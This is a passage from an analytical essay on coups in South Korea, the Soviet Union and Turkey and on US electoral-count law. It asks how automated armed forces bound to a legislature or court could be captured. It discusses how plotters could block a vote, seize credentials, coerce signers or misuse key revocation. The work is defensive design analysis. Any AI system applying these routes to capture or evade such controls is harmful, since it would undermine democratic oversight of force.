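Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled military flights over central Seoul, said he held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what they were for. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who served under Lee, told the Constitutional Court that Lee had ordered him to bring members out of the building. Cho said he had told reinforcements to wait and not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

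Even the commanders who passed on Yoon's orders set limits. Lee told his men to go unarmed. Park An-su, the army chief of staff and Yoon's martial law commander, forbade the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds. The Seoul court took both decisions into account when it sentenced the two men. But it attributed the lack of direct violence by Lee's troops to citizens who resisted and to field officers and soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly, rather than to Lee.

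The delays mattered because the Assembly was slow too. While aides piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers, Woo waited more than ten minutes after opening the session for staff to register the motion properly. Some members shouted at him to hurry, but he wanted to leave no procedural flaw that Yoon could use to dispute the result.

Of the 190 members who voted, 18 belonged to Yoon's own party. The motion passed with 39 votes to spare, so it would have failed if soldiers or police had kept out another 40 of those members.

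Soldiers began to leave the building soon after the vote, but Yoon took almost three and a half hours to lift martial law. Prosecutors allege that in the meantime he told Lee by phone that he could declare martial law a second or third time.

### Soldiers at the election commission

Soldiers reached the election commission first, more than an hour before any landed at the Assembly. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had ordered an inspection of the commission's computer systems. The soldiers restricted access to the building, took the phones of staff on duty and filmed the equipment, all without a warrant. According to the Seoul court, the head of military intelligence, Moon Sang-ho, had planned with the defence minister and others to detain the commission's staff and seize its servers.

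The raiders in Guinea-Bissau destroyed a server to prevent an election result, whereas Yoon's soldiers wanted data from an election that was already over. If they had come back with something that looked like proof of fraud, Yoon could have claimed that the members voting against him had never lawfully won their seats.

Automated forces that counted the Assembly's votes would need a list of its members, and that list would be based on the commission's records. Someone who altered those records could change which votes the forces counted without going near the chamber.

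### A court with three empty seats

The vote ended martial law but left Yoon in command of the army. To suspend him, the Assembly had to impeach him, which required 200 votes, two-thirds of its members. The first attempt, on 7 December, failed because most of his party stayed away and only 195 members took part. A week later the motion passed by 204 votes to 85, with 12 members of Yoon's party in favour, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea’s Impeachment*. His powers passed to the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, and the Constitutional Court had to decide whether to remove him permanently.

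The court should have nine judges. The Assembly chooses three, the chief justice of the Supreme Court nominates three, and the president picks three and formally appoints all nine. But the court had only six that December, because three judges' terms had ended on 17 October and the two main parties could not agree on how to replace them. *Put the Constitutional Court back on track*, a 다음뉴스 editorial from that November, criticized the deadlock.

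By law, the court needs at least seven judges to hear a case. With six, it would have had to stop work, but it had suspended that rule three days before the judges left. Lee Jin-sook, the head of the broadcasting regulator, had asked the court to do so, according to 한국법률일보, a Korean legal newspaper. The Assembly had impeached her in August, which suspended her from office, and she argued that without a quorum her trial would never take place. Within four days, the judges unanimously agreed to set the rule aside for seats left empty by expired terms.

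Yoon had appointed Lee Jin-sook, and two months later the ruling she obtained allowed the court to hear the case against him. DW reported that all six judges attended the court's first meeting on the case.

Automated forces that enforced the statutory quorum would have rejected every ruling the court made with six judges, just as they would have rejected the Polish tribunal's ruling of March 2016. But forces that let a court suspend its own quorum would have to let a bad court do the same, even with only three judges left. Designers could allow an arbiter to lower its quorum only to a fixed minimum, and only when someone else has failed to fill the empty seats.

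The empty seats also reduced the number of judges Yoon needed on his side. Removing a president takes six votes, however many judges are sitting, so keeping a seat empty helped Yoon as much as a judge's vote against removal. He would have needed four such votes on a full court of nine, but he needed three with eight judges and only one with six.

### The fight over appointments

The Assembly elected three new judges on 26 December. Han, as acting president, refused to appoint them until the parties agreed, and the Assembly impeached him the next day. The finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, took over and appointed two of the three. The Korea Times' *Eight-member bench of Constitutional Court to expedite Yoon's impeachment trial* (2025) reports that one was the opposition's candidate and the other the ruling party's. Choi held back the third, Ma Eun-hyuk, saying he could not confirm an agreement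 between the parties.

On 27 February 2025 the court ruled unanimously that Choi had violated the Assembly's right to help choose the court's members. 한국법률일보 quotes the court's reasoning that a president may withhold an appointment only if the candidate is unqualified or the election broke the law. Choi still didn't appoint Ma, and the court had no means of enforcing its ruling.

On 24 March the court threw out the case against Han, who became acting president again. According to The Korea Times (2025), five judges voted against removing him and one voted for it. The other two thought the impeachment was invalid because the Assembly had applied the simple majority required for a prime minister. They believed that impeaching an acting president took the two-thirds majority required for a president.

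On 27 December the speaker declared that Han was suspended, and Yoon's party replied that 192 votes were not enough. Han chose to step aside. This dispute could have been dangerous with an automated army hard-coded to defer to the Assembly. If Han had refused, the army would have had to determine which majority applied before it could determine whether to obey him or Choi, and the court took 87 days to settle the case.

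The court's eight judges unanimously removed Yoon on 4 April, 111 days after the Assembly impeached him. Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, notes that two of them were due to retire on 18 April. If the ruling had come two weeks later and their seats had not been filled, six judges would have remained, and one dissent would have put Yoon back in command. The presidential office lowered its flag 20 minutes after the ruling, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court upholds impeachment of President Yoon* on the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law.

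Han then appointed Ma and nominated two people of his own choice to seats about to become vacant. The court suspended those two nominations before they took effect.

During the trial, the president's powers passed from Yoon to Han, from Han to Choi and back to Han, and the army accepted each change. Appointments were the weak point, because both acting presidents kept seats empty on the court that was trying Yoon, and they did it without using soldiers. Their motives are hard to establish, and Choi's two appointments did make it harder for Yoon to stay in office. But a president planning a coup in a country with a similar arbiter could leave its seats empty for months beforehand.

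### The criminal trials

South Korean courts have since punished the people who gave the orders.

| Defendant | Post in December 2024 | Sentence at first trial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Life |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 30 years |
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo | Head of the Capital Defense Command | 15 years |
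| Moon Sang-ho | Head of the Defense Intelligence Command | 12 years |
| Cho Ji-ho | National police chief | 12 years |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff and martial law commander | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Head of the Army Special Warfare Command | 9 years |

Kwak received the shortest of these sentences, although the court thought he had played the leading part in trying to stop the vote. He had written a full statement early on and testified consistently against Yoon.

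In February 2026, judges convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison rather than death, as prosecutors had requested. According to 한 (2026), in *[12·3 계엄 2년] '내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*, they spared him the death penalty because he did not seem to have planned very carefully, he had tried to limit the use of force, and there was hardly any violence. Yoon argues on appeal that blocking the Assembly for part of a day could not have disabled it. Prosecutors are again asking for the death penalty. The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to 홍 (2026), in *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나*.

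One of Yoon's prison sentences is already final. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year term for denying Cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the official proclamation afterwards to hide this, and using his security service to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut another sentence from 30 years to 23. The court found that he had sent drones over North Korea to provoke a reaction and create a pretext for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

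The courts have been stricter about proof against people who went along with the plan. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court found for the first time that the martial law was an insurrection, but it overturned Han's 15-year sentence and sent his case back. It required strict proof that he meant to subvert the constitution each time he acted, and it rejected his conviction for helping to create the appearance of a Cabinet meeting. The next day the governing Democratic Party began seeking the chief justice's impeachment, which fits Gardbaum's warning that judges who decide such disputes make enemies of the winners.

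In another trial, prosecutors want a 15-year sentence for Kim Myung-soo, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time, for failing to act. They accuse him of watching in real time as soldiers blocked the Assembly and of ignoring his staff's advice to pull them out. He says the declaration of martial law had taken away his authority over the troops. His verdict is due on 24 December, according to 이 (2026), in *계엄 못 막았나 안 막았나…'내란 부작위' 법원 판단 보니*.

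These prison sentences give the next generation of South Korean generals a strong reason to refuse an order like Yoon's. In an automated army, the threat of prison would still deter the few people who could give orders, but plotters would no longer need the colonels who might have stalled for fear of it.

### What saved the vote

Article 77 didn't help the members get through the gates, but once they were inside, it let them require the president to lift martial law by majority vote. Without it, the 190 members' vote would have been only a protest. The article also gave the soldiers a clear point at which to leave, and they left without waiting for Yoon.

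The members got in through the gates, which the police opened for about half an hour, and by climbing unguarded parts of the wall. Most of the opposition had arrived by the time the session opened. Choo Kyung-ho, who led Yoon's party in the Assembly, went on trial for obstructing the vote. A court acquitted him, observing that the motion could have passed without any of his party's 108 members.

The soldiers' reluctance gave members time to vote. Special forces were inside the building for almost half an hour before the vote, with only aides and furniture in their way, and could surely have reached the chamber if they had been determined to. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to how passively soldiers and police carried out their duties. That seems right, as long as "passive" includes the colonel who delayed the helicopters. The troops took about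 45 minutes from the first landing to break into the building. If they had landed 40 minutes earlier and moved at the same speed, they would have been inside before midnight, almost an hour before the session began.

Suppose the soldiers and police had all been machines, built to obey the president only until the Assembly's records showed a valid vote to end martial law. The rule would have worked better than it did in 2024, because the machines would have stopped at about one in the morning whatever their commanders wanted, and Yoon's delay of three and a half hours would have made no difference. But he could have signed a new decree at five past one, and machines that treated each decree separately would have started enforcing martial law again. To prevent this, designers would have to make the machines reject new decrees until the Assembly had met freely.

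Members would have found it much harder to get into the building. Machines would not have misread an order and let them through for half an hour, and a few cheap cameras could have watched the wall. The machines would also have had none of the soldiers' reluctance. At half past midnight parliament had not yet voted, so they would still have had to obey a commander's order to empty the chamber. They would probably have emptied it before members could hold the vote that was supposed to stop them.

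South Korea therefore supports the claim that coups become easier, at least where forces defer to a legislature only after it has voted. The same night also provides some evidence against that claim. Yoon's decree lacked the required signatures, so machines that checked its form, as in the discussion of Myanmar, would not have accepted it at 22:28. The length of the resulting delay is uncertain. His defence minister was part of the plan and would have signed at once. Prosecutors said the prime minister signed a backdated proclamation a few days later, so he might have signed that evening if the army had refused to move without his signature.

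### The minutes before the vote

If the machines would stop at the 151st vote, a plotter would focus on preventing that vote. Yoon announced martial law before trying to close the Assembly, at an hour when most members were awake and in Seoul. A more careful president would surround the building before the announcement and choose a night during the parliamentary recess. He would detain the speaker and the two deputy speakers at home, since the session needs someone to preside. He could also try to keep the vote from being recorded. Soldiers cut the power to part of the Assembly's basement about five minutes after the members had voted. If they had cut power to the chamber ten minutes earlier, the electronic voting system might not have produced a result.

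A president could do all this with very few people. The machines would follow his orders as their lawful commander until the vote, so he would not need any colonels. He would only have to stay an hour or two ahead of the Assembly.

One remedy is to forbid automated forces to enter or surround the legislature unless its speaker asks them to. The machines could then refuse an order like the one Kwak received without waiting for a vote or judging whether the emergency was real. Yoon also sent police, and another president might send them instead of the machines, but the plan would then depend again on people who might be reluctant to carry it out.

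Changing the default would help more. Under Article 77, martial law continues until the Assembly ends it, so stopping the vote keeps it going. If martial law lapsed after, say, six hours unless 151 members approved it, a president who blocked the vote would cause his own decree to lapse. Yoon's party had 108 seats, so he would have needed 43 more votes, which soldiers could have obtained only by forcing members to vote for him. The drawback is that an enemy could end martial law by killing or scattering the members. But South Korea's forces don't need martial law to fight an invasion, so they would lose only their extra powers over civilians.

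Designers could also let members vote from wherever they are. On 3 December that would have made the gates, the wall and the helicopters irrelevant, since the phone networks stayed up all night and members were broadcasting live from their cars. But it would have given Yoon a reason to shut the networks down. The machines would then have had to decide whether votes arriving over a damaged network came from the members or from someone else using their phones.

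## The Soviet Union, 1991, and Turkey, 2016: seizing command credentials and broadcasting

Even if an arbiter decides freely, its decision has to reach the forces. In Guinea-Bissau, armed men destroyed election records so there would be no result to send. Plotters in the Soviet Union in August 1991 and in Turkey in July 2016 tried instead to control what soldiers heard. The Soviet plotters cut the president's telephone lines and announced that he was ill. The Turkish plotters sent a martial-law order through the armed forces' message system and made a newsreader read their statement on state television. The Soviet coup collapsed after three days and the Turkish coup overnight.

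### Gorbachev's lines go dead

In August 1991, the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. He was due to sign a treaty on 20 August giving the Soviet republics more autonomy, and hardliners wanted to stop the signing. The plot's leaders included KGB head Vladimir Kryuchkov and defence minister Dmitry Yazov (Savranskaya 2011, *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*).

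A team of officers followed Gorbachev everywhere with a briefcase containing a terminal through which he could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates testimony that members of the team and their commander in Moscow gave to prosecutors investigating the coup. At 16:32 on 18 August all the team's lines failed except a radio telephone, and that stopped working within the hour. The senior officer on duty, Vladimir Kirillov, asked General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, what was happening. Varennikov told him that the lines were supposed to be off, that this would last 24 hours and that the president knew about it.

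In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff division responsible for the terminal. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had already heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee had taken power, and he doubted the explanation. At 8:30 his superior ordered him to bring the terminal and its officers back to Moscow, but he could not telephone them until a deputy head of the KGB gave permission. The officers left the residence by 14:00 and flew out that evening on the president's plane with the terminal, whose memory was now blank.

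State television had meanwhile replaced its programmes with *Swan Lake* and reported that Gorbachev was ill. His vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, took over as the committee's figurehead, claiming to fill a vacancy that the plotters had created by locking up the president, as a vice-president did in Myanmar thirty years later. The officers due to relieve Kirillov that morning heard the news on a transistor radio, after KGB border guards had turned them away at the gate. They knew that Gorbachev was well because nobody had cancelled his flight to Moscow, but most Soviet soldiers had no such clue.

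### Who held the other briefcases?

Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, each had a terminal too. Witnesses disagreed about what the two men could do without Gorbachev's. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president disabled the whole system. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, the prosecutor Valentin Stepankov concluded that the generals, whose forces had the weapons, had never needed the president's approval. The article distinguishes codes that authorise a launch from codes that make one physically possible, and compares this to the difference between owning something and possessing it.

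The testimony about Foros is fairly solid, because Kirillov and Boldyrev were at opposite ends of the line and gave the same time for its failure. What senior commanders did is much less certain. Tsypkin reports that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces, but this is based largely on the memoirs of the air force chief, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who became defence minister after the coup.

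Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes himself and made all three briefcases useless. Tsypkin says instead that operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining terminals, one of which was Moiseyev's, and counts Moiseyev among the coup's supporters. The Los Angeles Times (1991) noted in a correction that nobody had established that Moiseyev supported the coup and that Gorbachev denied it. Both Shaposhnikov and Moiseyev had good reason to present themselves as the man who kept the missiles safe.

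Yanaev probably never received a terminal. Soviet succession rules provided one for a vice-president who replaced the president, but only the military could activate it. Tsypkin thinks officers were in no hurry to do so for Yanaev, whose hands shook at his press conference. Gorbachev had been in no position to know whether the weapons stayed under central control, but on 2 September he assured the US senator Sam Nunn that they "absolutely" had. According to the National Security Archive (2021), Nunn was not reassured.

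A credential proves only that someone has it, not that they have a right to office. By the night of 19 August the General Staff had Gorbachev's terminal, while Gorbachev, still the lawful president, had none. Yazov's terminal is a harder case because the state had issued it to him as defence minister. That office didn't entitle him to replace the president, but forces that obeyed any valid terminal would have obeyed his.

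Tsypkin attributes the weakness to politics rather than technology. The KGB ran the president's bodyguard and his telephone lines, and officers who should have protected the terminal gave way out of long habit. Human soldiers were therefore a poor check at Foros, but they did better in Moscow, where key army units eventually disobeyed the plotters and sided with Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic.

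Yeltsin later divided the KGB's guards and communications between separate agencies. By 2004 Vladimir Putin had recombined them in a service that answers only to him. This protects him from the rest of the security services, but that service could isolate him as the KGB isolated Gorbachev. An arbiter would be safer if different agencies guarded its members and carried its messages.

### A martial-law order on the real network

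The Turkish plotters meant to start at 3 a.m. on Saturday 16 July 2016, when most people would be asleep. On Friday afternoon, a major went to intelligence headquarters and revealed the plot. Kilford (2018), in *The Night That Shook a Nation*, considers this the main reason they failed, because they then had to start about six hours early, in Friday-night traffic. Turkey's government blames followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen. Gülen called the coup a hoax staged by President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, but Kilford thinks the uprising was far too large to have been staged.

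At about 21:00 the plotters seized the chief of the General Staff, General Hulusi Akar, in his office. They then sent three messages from his headquarters through MEDAS, the system that carries documents to every unit. The first gave senior posts to plotters, the second gave instructions to units, and the third declared martial law in the name of a "Peace at Home Council". Hürriyet Daily News' *The moment the coup attempt started to foil* puts the last message at 22:21, although Kilford says all three went out an hour earlier.

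The messages came over the real network from the real headquarters. The martial-law order carried the names of a colonel and of Brigadier General Mehmet Partigöç, the head of personnel. Kriter's *15 Temmuz Darbe Girişimi Başarılı Olsaydı* reports that the title of the council's chairman appeared above them, but Hürriyet Daily News points out that the order did not give his name or rank.

General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, became suspicious of the messages. They had the highest urgency level, which officers understood to mean that they came from the chief of staff, but Partigöç had no authority to use that level after working hours. Dündar tried to reach Akar and his deputy, failed, and gave orders not to obey them. A senior source told Hürriyet Daily News that many units might have been fooled, at least at first, if the plotters had got the form right. Partigöç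 denied any part in the coup. According to the pro-government newspaper Yeni Şafak, he told prosecutors that he had only let a subordinate send messages that an aide to the deputy chief had brought.

Software could have caught this mistake more reliably than Dündar did by comparing the sender's rank with the urgency level. But it would have accepted the same order if Akar had signed it.

The air force chief, General Abidin Ünal, was at a wedding when he learned of the coup shortly before midnight. Before the plotters caught him, he declared in an order that the air operations centre in Ankara had fallen, that its orders were illegal, and that only orders from the centre at Eskişehir were valid. He also had a colonel cut off the Ankara centre's electricity, computers and telephones. At Eskişehir, another colonel had already removed a brigadier who seemed to be doing nothing to stop the plotters'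 aircraft.

### Television, and a video call

About 300 soldiers took over the Ankara studios of TRT, the state broadcaster, according to Yeni Şafak's *Occupation of TRT* (2016). A lieutenant colonel was preparing to read the plotters' statement himself, but a caller told him to give it to a newsreader. Tijen Karaş read it at gunpoint at 00:13. In it, the plotters accused the president of destroying secular democracy and declared the government dismissed.

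Thirteen minutes later Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk, a private channel, by video call. The presenter, Hande Fırat, held her phone up to the camera for five minutes while he blamed a small minority in the armed forces and told people to go into the streets. At 00:52 Dündar confirmed on television that the General Staff was not behind the coup. Mosques repeated the president's appeal over their loudspeakers, and the phone company Turkcell sent it as a text message in his name.

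The plotters knew communications mattered, and their target list for Istanbul included TRT's offices and two telecoms buildings. But they didn't send troops to the Istanbul building that housed CNN Türk until about 3 a.m., two and a half hours after the call ended. Soldiers then occupied the newsroom to force the channel off the air, its managing editor told Bettoni (2016), in *Turkey, the coup seen by CNN Turk*. Rebel pilots had also begun bombing parliament, but by morning most of the rebels were giving up. Kilford estimates that some 250 civilians died. The Small Wars Journal (2025) disputes the official account of who killed them, and cites at least 71 legal cases that cleared soldiers of responsibility.

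### Singh's theory of what soldiers expect

Naunihal Singh, whose account of coups Davidson drew on, argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Two older accounts compete with his: that a coup is a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and that it is a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

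An example with invented numbers shows how, in such a game, an officer can join a coup even though he prefers the government. A colonel values staying loyal alongside a fellow colonel at 2, joining the coup alongside him at 1, and fighting him at 0. If he thinks the other colonel will join with probability *p*, loyalty is worth 2(1 − *p*) to him and joining is worth *p*, so joining is better once *p* exceeds two-thirds. If a broadcast raises his estimate from a half to three-quarters, he will change sides even though his opinion of the plotters hasn't improved.

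Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He looks closely at seven attempts in Ghana and the 1991 Soviet attempt. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. In the data, coups led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by junior ones. Singh thinks this is because generals are better able to make a coup's success seem inevitable. The correlation is only weak evidence for that explanation, because generals usually also have more troops.

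The Soviet case is stronger evidence, because the plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, and a theory of coups as battles would wrongly predict that they won. Yeltsin's side spread misinformation about soldiers deserting the plotters in large numbers, and the plotters became so unsure of their own troops that they called off the attack on his parliament. Orbach (2017) summarizes Singh's argument this way in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*.

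Singh thinks a broadcast works by creating common knowledge, because each officer hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. It should announce that the coup has already succeeded, not dwell on grievances. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, he criticised the Turkish plotters for using a newsreader. A general who shows his face takes a risk he would accept only if he expected to win. In 1981, King Juan Carlos of Spain likewise appeared on television himself, in uniform, to oppose a coup.

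Turkey is also the critics' favourite counterexample. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points out that several coups have failed even though the plotters held the national broadcaster. Orbach argues, surely correctly, that no plotter can now silence every channel. He also argues that Singh underrates crowds. But the Turkish plotters broadcast an anonymous list of complaints on one station, and the president answered on another within 15 minutes, so their failure is weak evidence of what a good broadcast can do.

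Orbach's other objection, that Singh leaves out ideology, matters more for hard-coding. In February 1936 junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and assassinated political and military leaders. The army's senior leaders wavered until Emperor Hirohito ordered them to put the revolt down. After that nobody influential could support the rebels, and suppressing them took three days only because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

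Few human armies have come closer to hard-coded deference than this one. Even the rebels accepted the emperor's authority as divine, and they hoped only to replace his advisers with their own people. This supports the claim that plotters will try to capture whatever their army obeys, although these plotters still used troops in the attempt.

### What carries over to machines

Machines that obey only authenticated rulings would act the same way regardless of what was on television or what the next battalion did, so neither plotters nor their opponents could win them over by bluffing. Yeltsin's rumours could not have made an automated tank change sides, and Erdoğan's call could have moved crowds, police and technicians but not the automated forces. An automated army would also change sides as fast as a valid message could reach it, leaving both camps less time to react than when a human army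 changes sides piecemeal.

No arbiter ruled for the Turkish plotters, so forces hard-coded to obey parliament or a court would have ignored both the martial-law order and the broadcast. The Turkish case is therefore evidence against the claim that hard-coding this obedience makes coups easier, as long as the arbiter's credentials are harder to seize than a general's office.

In the Soviet case, the outcome would have depended on who could declare a president unfit. If the vice-president, Yanaev, could have done so alone, his signature would have given the plotters control of the whole army. If the forces had needed the legislature to confirm the declaration, the plotters would have needed its chairman, Anatoly Lukyanov. He took part in their discussions but refused to join the committee, and under hard-coding the plotters would have tried much harder to persuade him.

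### Signatures, split keys, expiry and revocation

A digital signature depends on a pair of matching keys, which are very long numbers. The arbiter keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to every unit. To sign a ruling, the arbiter's computer combines the text with the private key to produce a third number, the signature. Units can use the public key to check that the signature fits the text, but not to create a signature. The check fails if anyone changes a single letter of the ruling.

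A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this text. It doesn't show who that person was, whether they still hold office, or whether the text is true. A validly signed notice that Gorbachev was ill would still have been false. A signature also can't ensure that a message arrives. The plotters didn't have to forge anything in Gorbachev's name, because he could not contradict them from Foros.

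Splitting a key reduces the danger from any one holder. Each of nine judges could have a share, with any five shares enough to sign. Requiring more shares makes the key harder to misuse, but it also makes it easier to silence the court.

| Shares needed to sign, out of nine | Holders plotters must control to issue a ruling | Holders whose absence stops all rulings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
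| 7 | 7 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to ten, one more than the number of judges, so no setting is safe against both dangers. The Moscow Times reports that each holder of the three Soviet briefcases could authorise a launch alone. If so, the briefcases were not a split key. The system was closer to one after the coup, when, according to Time's *Where Is the Football*, Yeltsin's set worked only together with the defence minister's.

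Even when a key is split among several people, its use doesn't prove that they decided independently. Turkish plotters captured the chief of staff, his deputy and the air force chief in one night, so splitting a key among those three men would have given little protection. If judges hold the shares, someone also has to issue a new one whenever a judge retires. Whoever does that can decide who counts as a judge, much as the Honduran Congress could by replacing four judges.

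If signed orders expire after a set date, a stolen key or an outdated ruling can do less harm. But an order then lapses whether the arbiter chose not to renew it or was unable to. If Gorbachev had needed to renew his own authority every day, it would have lapsed on his second day in captivity. Expiry therefore suits emergency powers and temporary appointments better than an elected president's ordinary term, which already has an end date.

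Revoking a key means notifying units that it is no longer valid. General Ünal did much the same by hand when he told the air force to ignore its captured headquarters. The notice has to reach every unit, because any that miss it will go on accepting the old key. It also can't prove that the person revoking the key is right to do so. Pilots who received Ünal's order had to trust that he was free and loyal when he sent it. If Moiseyev did disable all three briefcases, he kept the plotters from using them but also locked out Gorbachev. Anyone who can cancel every other credential can largely determine who commands, so the power to revoke needs as much protection as the power to sign.

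### Signers with a gun at their back

None of these methods can show that a signer was willing. The Ankara Chief Public Prosecutor's Office's *Record of Statement of the Complainant* (2016) contains Akar's account of his night as a prisoner. Soldiers pushed him into a chair, covered his mouth and nose, and handcuffed him. They flew him to an air base, where an admiral read him a two-page text and told him everything would be fine if he signed it and read it on television. Akar refused, and he also refused an officer's offer to put him in touch with Gülen.

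This is Akar's own version, and he had a reputation to protect, because officials later criticised him for not warning the president that afternoon. Mehmet Dişli, the general Akar accuses of announcing the coup to him, told a court that he had been a captive himself. But the request is plausible. Yeni Şafak also reports that the plotters planned to send out the martial-law order with Akar's signature, and the order that went out had no chairman's name.

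Gorbachev refused to cooperate as well, and so did Win Myint in Myanmar. Three refusals don't show that officials usually hold out, because historians may never learn of the threats that worked. An arbiter with nine members would also give plotters nine people to threaten, some of them through their children.

One partial remedy is to delay the effect of any signed ruling that changes who commands the forces, so that the signers have time to withdraw it. Akar was a prisoner for about twelve hours, so a one-day delay would have let him disown anything he had signed. The plotters held Gorbachev for three days, so a one-day delay would not have helped him. A longer delay would keep the forces obeying the previous commander for longer, and he might be the person the arbiter was trying to remove.

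## The US Electoral Count Reform Act, 2022: choosing an arbiter with capture in mind

A delay before a signed ruling takes effect also gives another body time to correct it. The US Congress used delay this way in the Electoral Count Reform Act of December 2022, which sets out who has the final say when people dispute who won a state in a presidential election. The senators who wrote it let state governors decide first, but expected that a governor might one day certify the loser. Whoever wins the count becomes commander-in-chief, so the senators faced much the same problem as designers choosing an arbiter for automated forces.

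Americans elect a president through 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 of their votes to win. Each state appoints its share of electors, usually people pledged to the candidate who won the state's popular vote. The electors vote in December, and Congress counts their votes on 6 January with the vice-president presiding.

### The governor's tiebreaker

After the 1876 election, Congress received rival sets of electoral votes from Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina. The Cato Institute recounts that Florida's Republican governor certified electors for Rutherford Hayes, while the state's Democratic attorney general certified electors for Samuel Tilden. The state's canvassing board had ruled for Hayes only the day before the electors had to vote, so the Democrats had no time to go to court. Congress improvised a commission, which gave Hayes all three states.

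The Electoral Count Act of 1887 made Congress the arbiter of disputes over a state's electoral votes. If Congress received two sets of votes from one state, the House and the Senate each voted on which to accept. If they disagreed, Congress had to count the set that the governor had certified. The legal scholar Matthew Seligman, whose work the Cato Institute discusses, warned that a governor and one house could therefore overturn a state's result. If the governor certified the loser's electors and one house voted to accept them, Congress would have to count their votes even if the other house disagreed.

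The law had other weak points. One senator and one representative could force both houses to debate an objection. A provision from 1845 let a state's legislature appoint electors after election day if the state had "failed to make a choice", without defining what counted as failure.

After Donald Trump lost the 2020 election, he and his allies tried to exploit these gaps. Eisen told a Senate committee in *The Electoral Count Act* (2022) that they pressed governors and state legislators to change results, and put forward false electors in seven states Joe Biden had won. They then urged Vice-President Mike Pence to use the false votes to obstruct the count. Pence refused, and a mob attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. 147 members of Congress still voted to reject some of Biden's electors. The tiebreaker was never used, because no governor had certified a false set.

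Trump's side relied on lawyers, politicians and finally a crowd, not soldiers, and it tried to sway almost every institution that might decide who held the presidency. This fits the claim that plotters who can't use troops will target the arbiter, but it doesn't show that anyone gave up a plan to use troops and targeted the arbiter instead.

### From certificate to count

The 2022 Act gives each body a turn, and each turn has an end date. For the 2024 election the dates were as follows.

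| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Voters choose electors under state laws already in force |
| 11 December | Last day for governors to certify the electors |
| 16 December | Last day for a court to order a replacement certificate |
| 17 December | Electors vote |
| 6 January 2025 | Congress counts the votes |
| 20 January | The new presidential term begins |

The governor certifies the electors unless a state law in effect on election day expressly gives the job to another official. The certificate must follow state law as it stood before election day, so a legislature that dislikes the result can't rewrite the rules afterwards the way Togo's parliament rewrote the rules of succession in 2005. The certificate must also bear the state seal and a security feature, such as a watermark.

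The U.S. Code's *Presidential Elections and Vacancies* (2022) makes a certificate issued this way "conclusive in Congress". But if a state or federal court orders a different certificate before the day the electors meet, that one replaces it. A separate clause makes federal courts' rulings on questions of federal law conclusive too. That clause has no time limit, so lawyers could argue over whether a ruling after the deadline would still bind Congress.

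A candidate for president or vice-president who has a federal claim about the certificate can take it to a panel of three judges, two from the regional appeals court and one from the federal trial court. The panel must act as fast as it can. The losing side can then ask the Supreme Court to review the judgment directly, though the Court may decline.

The Act leaves Congress much less to decide. The vice-president's duties are "solely ministerial", which means opening the certificates and announcing the totals without judging any dispute. An objection needs signatures from one-fifth of each house, or 20 senators and 87 representatives when every seat is filled. Members can object only that the electors were not lawfully certified or that an elector's vote was not "regularly given". Senator Susan Collins, who led the drafting with Senator Joe Manchin, said in the Congressional Record (2022)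 that the second ground could cover a bribed elector or a vote cast on the wrong day. An objection succeeds only if both houses uphold it.

Eight senators and 139 representatives voted to reject electors in 2021. If the same members, and no others, had signed an objection under the new rule, they would have easily passed the threshold in the House but fallen well short in the Senate.

### The rogue governor

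Critics of the draft bill feared it would move the danger from Congress to the states. In the summer of 2022, politicians who denied that Biden had won were running for governor in several states. Democracy Docket's *A Trap or Not?* called it dangerous to treat such a governor's certificate as conclusive. It also pointed out that the bill gave candidates a fast federal hearing without creating any new right to sue. Federal judges might decide that vote-counting disputes belonged in state courts and refuse to hear them.

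Eisen objected that the winner might have too little time to challenge a false certification. A governor could wait until the last day to certify the loser, leaving six days for the whole case. An existing law required five days' notice before a three-judge panel could hear a claim against a state official, so the winner might have only one day left.

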